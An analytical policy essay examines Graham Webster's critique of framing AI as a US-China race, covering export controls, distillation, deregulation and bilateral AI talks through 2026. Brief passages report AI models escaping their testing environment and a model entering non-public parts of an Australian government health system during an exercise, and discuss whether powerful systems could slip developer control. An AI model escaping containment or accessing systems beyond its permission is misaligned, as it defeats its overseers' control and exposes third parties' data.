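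A lead can also matter without any takeoff. In Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic put the American companies six to nine months ahead of the best Chinese models and said that this "really matters", citing advanced cyber capabilities as an example. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but his claim is specific and does not depend on AGI, so it answers Webster better than most talk of a race. A lead of that length would be valuable if a crisis occurred before the Chinese models caught up.

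### Who would control the winning system?

Webster thinks that believers in the big moment also make an "insane assumption" that the system will stay under its developers' control. Many people who work on AI safety expect the opposite. Webster argues that if a machine is powerful enough to settle the rivalry between two great powers, its owners may be unable to control it. He was arguing from the believers' premises, so he did not need to expect the moment himself. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) raises the same objection to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who regards a Chinese lead in AI as a grave danger. Bauschard agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues.

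This objection has gained support since Webster made it. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from their testing environment. Sebastian Mallaby discusses the episode in CFR's *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models. It's About Compute*. A model that escapes a test is far from unstoppable, but this happened at one of the companies the United States would rely on to win the race.

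Control by the developers would not settle the matter either, because it leaves open whom the developers answer to. In May 2025 OpenAI began to present itself as a leader in "democratic AI" and promised to work closely with the US government (Hendrix, 2025, *OpenAI Is Wrapping Itself in the American Flag to Sell "Democratic AI"*). Webster told Hendrix that August that it was "completely nuts" to think that a system from OpenAI or Anthropic would be democratic because it was made in America. He also wrote in his newsletter, Here It Comes, that nobody can assume that systems under American control are "in any meaningful sense democratic", a passage he later quoted on Bluesky.

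*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) supports Webster's argument by defining democratic AI as systems whose development, alignment and governance are controlled or substantially influenced by democratic institutions. By that standard, a company that answers only to its board does not qualify, whatever country it is in. Webster also noticed that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for AI systems to be "objective" while objecting to mentions of diversity programmes. He had spent years translating Chinese regulations and recognised this kind of clause, which is vague enough to let officials forbid whatever they like.

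People who prefer American AI can make the more modest claim that American companies, unlike Chinese ones, face independent courts, a free press and voters who can replace the government. Webster's argument doesn't refute this claim, but it does rule out assuming that AI is democratic because it is American. Anyone making the comparison still has to show that those checks actually work on AI companies.

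### Progress since August 2025

Webster doubted Schmidt's forecast of Einstein-level machines, but it looks much less far-fetched now than when he discussed it. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems proved mathematical results that people had failed to prove for decades. Einstein's abilities went beyond proving things, though, and Schmidt's forecast runs to the 2030s.

Professional forecasters have also been too cautious. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In January 2026 the record was about five hours, and Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, her *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reported that a new model had already reached about twelve hours, with a plausible range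 of 5.3 to 66. On 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) presented new evidence from METR's tests of public models. The researchers added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

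In the same study, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model intensively wherever a computer can check the answer, as in code and mathematics. That is harder where success is poorly defined or takes a long time to appear, as in choosing a direction for research. This unevenness supports Webster's view that a single ranking leaves out a lot.

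Newer evidence further challenges Webster's claim that a winner-takes-all moment is only a bet. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up AI research. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. METR observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, contrary to what Arbel and Tokson had expected in May. Mowshowitz concludes that full self-improvement may be less than a year away.

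That is an extrapolation, and outsiders can't check much of the evidence behind it. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and the researchers were very uncertain how to interpret what they saw. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other AI developers go faster. If such information stays secret, Chinese laboratories will find it harder to follow the same path, and it becomes less safe to assume that they will stay only a few months behind.

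The bet is therefore more likely to succeed than it was in 2025, but it remains a bet because faster research does not by itself give one country lasting power over another. Webster's remark that he could hardly see a track has held up less well. METR's measurements show something like a track for software and AI research, and "a system that can do all of a laboratory's research" is a definite enough finish line to argue about. AGI is still not that definite, and these results do not show that an American system would be democratic or that its makers could control it.

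Webster was also dismissive of superintelligence in August 2025. He called himself agnostic about existential risk, but described the idea of a machine that breaks out and kills everyone as "fun sci-fi stuff" that did not need to be taken very seriously, partly because such events are hard to predict. That is a poor reason, since people insure their houses against fires they can't predict. By November 2026, the White House was using the word "superintelligence" for its talks with China about AI.

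He took other dangers seriously even then. He expected AI to make cyberattacks easier, and he worried that a moderately skilled person might use it to design harmful DNA sequences and have them made. Both dangers could arise without anyone building a superintelligence or winning a race. He thought both countries were paying reasonable attention to such risks, but neither had decided at what point a model becomes too dangerous to release openly. Both governments seemed to him more interested in getting their companies' open models used around the world.

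## Which policies does he think the framing distorts, and what does he propose instead?

People who see a race with China tend to judge products by their country of origin and to evaluate regulations by whether they slow American companies down. Webster has objected to both habits since 2020, although he doesn't always attribute them to the word "race". He mostly proposes ordinary domestic regulation that applies to companies of every nationality, along with narrow agreements with Beijing.

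### Huawei and TikTok

In the summer of 2020, the Trump administration was trying to shut Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and phones, out of mobile networks around the world, arguing that Beijing might use its equipment to spy. India had just banned TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps, and some Americans wanted the US to do the same. Webster discussed both cases that July in The Diplomat's *Graham Webster on TikTok, Huawei, and the US-China Tech Clash*.

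Webster took the danger from Huawei seriously because Chinese officials could compel the company to help gather intelligence, and he expected any resistance to erode if relations with the United States went badly wrong. But he objected to the "absolutism" of a complete ban. He said that nobody should let a suspect supplier near nuclear command and control, but that it is hard to see a threat to national security in a Pennsylvania grandparent who likes the camera on a Huawei phone. He wanted supporters of a ban to offer an impartial way to estimate and reduce the risks.

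Supporters of a ban have a good answer to Webster on mobile networks, which fall between his two examples. Australia's signals-intelligence agency argued in 2018 that 5G erases the old distinction between a network's sensitive core and its less sensitive edge. Replacing the equipment also takes years, so if Huawei would give in to Beijing during a crisis, as Webster supposed, a government has to act long before the crisis. His method might have led to something close to a ban on Huawei in networks, but not on its phones.

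Webster called the idea of TikTok as a national security threat "pretty speculative", though he thought the worries about privacy and censorship were real. He pointed out that the United States had no comprehensive law on how companies, foreign or American, handle data, and he proposed writing one, with independent auditors to check compliance. If TikTok then failed to comply, he would accept its exclusion, provided that American companies faced the same requirements. He did not expect those companies to lobby for such a law, because it would limit what they could earn from their users' data.

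One difficulty is that auditors can check where a company stores data more easily than they can tell whether someone has nudged its recommendations. Applying the same rule to every company could also still lead to different results. If the rule counted exposure to a rival government's orders as a risk in itself, TikTok would fail it and Instagram would pass. In 2024, without waiting for general rules, Congress passed a law that named TikTok and required its Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell it or face a ban. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, accepting the government's concern about data collection. A year later, ByteDance moved TikTok's American business into a joint venture in which it kept a minority stake. When Webster spoke to Hendrix in August 2025, he noted that the United States still had no central privacy law.

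### Alliances of democracies

In the autumn of 2021, Webster and Justin Sherman, a fellow at the Atlantic Council, criticised a broader policy of forming groups of democracies to develop technology together and rely less on China. Their *Foreign Affairs* article, *The Fall and Rise of Techno-Globalism*, began with a summit of the Quad (Australia, India, Japan and the United States). As expected, the Quad's statements on technology left out the word "China", but they also left out "global", a word that all four governments had once used almost by reflex when discussing the internet.

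Techno-globalism was the belief that free exchange of technology across borders is good in itself and helps to spread political and economic freedom. Webster and Sherman admitted that its most utopian hopes had failed, but they saw the new groupings, such as a British-led effort to find alternatives to Huawei, as a "defensive and reactive response to a deeper problem". At best, they thought, like-minded countries might find common ground there before turning to global challenges. The groupings could just as easily become busywork, since democracies also disagree about technology, as the United States and the European Union had for years over data.

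The two men thought a divided technological world would be a mistake. Separate networks would require duplicating very complex supply chains, and cyberattacks would cross the divide anyway. They also argued that rivals who depend on each other have more reason not to cripple each other's infrastructure.

*The Fall and Rise of Techno-Globalism* proposed a "pragmatic" techno-globalism instead, which would accept connection with China as a fact and manage the dangers of that connection one at a time. It called for a federal privacy law and for scrutiny of surveillance technology from democracies as well as autocracies. It also argued that officials should restrict research in a few areas that bear on security and reaffirm openness elsewhere, including for students with ties to China. The paper favoured working with other democracies, so long as everyone involved recognised that the problems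 were global.

Jared Cohen and Richard Fontaine had already made the opposing case in CNAS's *Uniting the Techno-Democracies* (2020). They argued that autocracies had caught up in technology, with China at the forefront, but that democracies had the advantage of a long history of multilateral cooperation. It is also much easier to get a dozen friendly governments to agree than all governments. A later report from the Council on Foreign Relations went further and declared that "the era of the global internet is over". A writer for Lawfare disputed this conclusion, arguing that freedom is the West's strategic advantage.

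Events have also cast doubt on the claim that interdependence encourages restraint. Washington has used China's need for American chips against it, and Beijing has likewise put export controls on the rare earths that American manufacturers need. But the two governments then agreed to a truce under which China suspended its rare-earth controls, so their ability to hurt each other may also have limited how far they went.

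Governments have since moved towards blocs. Trump formed Pax Silica, an alliance to make AI supply chains less reliant on China, according to CNN (quoted in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI*, 2026). More than two dozen countries and the European Union have joined, while Xi's rival organisation has 29 members. Software developers have paid less attention to the divide. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, Chinese models' share of use rose from under 15 percent to over 54 percent in a year, and CNN names Airbnb and DoorDash among the American companies that use them. OpenRouter's customers are not typical of all AI users, but Webster and Sherman were right that governments would struggle to keep the technology inside political blocs.

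### Chip export controls

The United States limits sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China so that Chinese companies and the Chinese military can't match American computing power. Webster's comments on these export controls mostly concern their side effects. In 2020 he told The Diplomat that Washington's use of the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence, had "only strengthened" the Chinese government's resolve to build an independent technology industry. In 2025 he told Hendrix that compute limits might push Chinese money into more productive uses if scale did not decide the outcome. He didn't call for lifting the controls in either interview.

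Dario Amodei of Anthropic made the most ambitious case for export controls in a January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He expected that building AI better than almost all people at almost everything would take millions of chips and could happen as soon as 2026 or 2027. If China could not get those chips, the United States and its allies might be the only ones with such systems, at least for a while, and could turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. His argument rests on the same winner-takes-all bet, and Anthropic also benefits when its Chinese competitors are short of chips.

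A more modest case rests on how far behind China is. David Feith, a former Trump administration official, cites an estimate that Huawei would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, at most about 2.3 percent of the roughly 6.89 million on the American side. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* reports that chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon supplied 96 percent of the computing capacity it counted in late 2025. Webster was probably right that pressure hardened China's resolve, but China was not yet producing many AI chips.

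US export controls have had mixed effects on Chinese AI. In *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI*, an article for AI Frontiers, the historian Chris Miller (2025) found that the controls had not stopped Chinese laboratories from making highly competitive models, but had kept Chinese cloud companies from building much AI infrastructure abroad. He thought the controls might also make it harder for China to deploy its models at scale. This complicates Webster's point about productive investment. A company needs chips to run a model for its customers as well as to train it, so a shortage also slows the practical uses that Webster thought might pay off.

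Another side effect of the controls, according to CNN, was that Chinese developers turned to open models to compete with the leading American systems because they lacked chips and capital. Those models then spread around the world. The controls may still be worthwhile if Washington mainly worries about China's best model, but they may have made things worse if it worries about whose technology other countries adopt.

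American policy in 2026 has not settled which worry comes first. In January the administration reopened a path for selling Nvidia's H200 chip to China while members of Congress were trying to restrict Chinese use of American chips through the cloud. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) concluded that these developments sent mixed signals about the United States' ultimate goal, which is close to what Webster says about the race. By April, Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) was arguing that controls alone would largely fail to slow China, only partly because of smuggling.

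In November the administration tightened the rules on Chinese companies renting time abroad on advanced chips they couldn't import. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November requires licences for advanced chips used in data centres that supply "significant" computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies. It also requires licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. Officials nevertheless said in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that they wanted the world to adopt American technology. A Malaysian company that now has to wait for a licence may find a Chinese supplier more attractive.

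### Distillation

Chip controls also can't stop a company from learning from its rivals' models. In distillation, developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, for instance by sending the stronger model many questions and collecting its answers. In September 2026 the US government accused Chinese companies of doing this with American models, as OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of doing in early 2025. The practice is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

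Outsiders can't easily tell how much distillation has helped Chinese laboratories. If it accounts for most of their progress, the laboratories depend on American companies staying ahead, and may find it harder to overtake those companies than to keep up with them. In that case, Washington would do better to help American companies detect mass copying than to count Chinese chips. The accusation that Chinese laboratories distil American models also supports Webster's earlier point that the two countries' technology sectors are intertwined, though that is unlikely to reassure American officials.

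### Deregulation

The usual argument for deregulation is that rules slow American companies and let China overtake them. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a moratorium on state AI laws, and Hendrix told Webster that many of its supporters seemed to want to "throw off the shackles" to win the race. Webster replied that he could not see where anyone would then find "any leverage to actually regulate the Americans". An international agreement might restrain Chinese companies, and other countries could limit what American companies did within their borders, but neither would contain a dangerous system that an American company built at home.

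He overstated the problem at home. A month before the interview, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, and that September California passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. But he was right that foreign governments would have little influence. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump said the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

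Besides the privacy law, Webster proposed that governments push or coerce companies into stopping their chatbots from sounding confident about things they cannot get right. That would do nothing about the catastrophic risks he had just raised. On those risks, supporters of deregulation can answer that rules binding only American companies would add little safety if Chinese laboratories built the same systems a few months later. This is a serious objection to acting alone but a weak argument for having no rules, because Chinese officials could say the same about American laboratories, and that shared concern gives both governments a reason to talk.

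### The agenda that Webster and Hass proposed

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California in November 2023 that their governments would hold talks on AI. Two months later, Webster and Ryan Hass published *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* at Brookings, where Hass is a China specialist, suggesting what the talks should cover. They warned that "AI" could mean anything from self-driving cars to "a potential robot apocalypse", and that officials would make no progress unless they picked specific problems.

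Webster and Hass began with the hardest subject, military use. Both armed forces already had AI in their aircraft and targeting systems, so giving it up was unachievable. They therefore proposed common expectations for how rigorously each side should test such systems before fielding them. For an early success, they suggested an understanding that only humans can make nuclear launch decisions.

Their other proposals were more technical. American and Chinese researchers could work together on climate risks or disease if they could share data, but each government fears what the other might do with satellite readings or human genomes. Experts from both countries could develop standards for sharing such data safely, perhaps with techniques that let a developer train a model on the data without seeing the sensitive information. The two governments could also make their systems for labelling AI-generated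 content compatible, since labels are of little use if each country has its own system.

Webster and Hass wanted the talks to exclude US chip controls and Chinese surveillance. They argued that China would not talk the United States out of the controls, and that American criticism of the surveillance, "however justified", would lead to a dead end. They feared that including these subjects would turn the talks into another forum for "ritual airing of grievances".

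The drawback of this approach is that Beijing would have to set aside the AI issue it cares about most. Chinese officials may see little reason to help with American worries about safety while Washington refuses to discuss chips. Webster and Hass were betting that some dangers worry both governments enough to make agreement worthwhile anyway.

### The talks from 2024 to 2026

The first meeting, in Geneva in May 2024, went much as they had feared. American officials raised China's misuse of AI, Chinese officials protested against American restrictions, and the two sides did not meet again in that format under Biden. The early success on nuclear weapons came from the leaders themselves, when Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. Their statement of principle included no way to check whether either country kept to it.

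The two governments revived the idea of an AI dialogue after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. They held the first session in September as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that each government alert the other to AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. In *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the American trade representative kept chip export controls out of the talks, as Webster and Hass had advised.

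Days later, during Xi's visit to Washington, the leaders agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, in which the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese government called them the "AI Dialogue". Trump had begun using "super intelligence" because he disliked the word AI, so the American name is not evidence that either government had decided to discuss machines far beyond human ability. According to Reuters, the Chinese foreign ministry welcomed the new term. Its use could easily cause the kind of confusion that Webster warned about with AGI.

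Grievances came up again despite the narrower agenda. Xi told Trump that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths and "not guard against each other", which CNN took as a reference to American efforts to contain China. CNN judged that the summit produced little of substance on AI.

The incident channel is specific enough to be useful, but many of its details are still missing. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had explained who would staff it, what counted as a reportable incident or what should happen after an alert. It is unclear, for example, whether Washington should tell Beijing about an event like one OpenAI disclosed, in which one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government system for health statistics during an internal exercise in June.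 OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned that without shared criteria one government might mistake a technical accident for an attack.

Bessent also wanted the November round to cover pre-release checks on advanced systems and human authority over consequential decisions. The request for checks is in tension with his government's case for deregulation, and it suggests that American officials can worry about losing control of AI while trying to beat China at it. But China's public summary listed neither subject, and officials who met to negotiate trade are poorly suited to agree on military testing standards. The published plans also don't mention Webster and Hass's proposals on data sharing and labelling.

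Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the same day new restrictions on Chinese access to American chips took effect. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination on AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes a warm meeting, with a brief hug, amid "fresh friction" over the chips.
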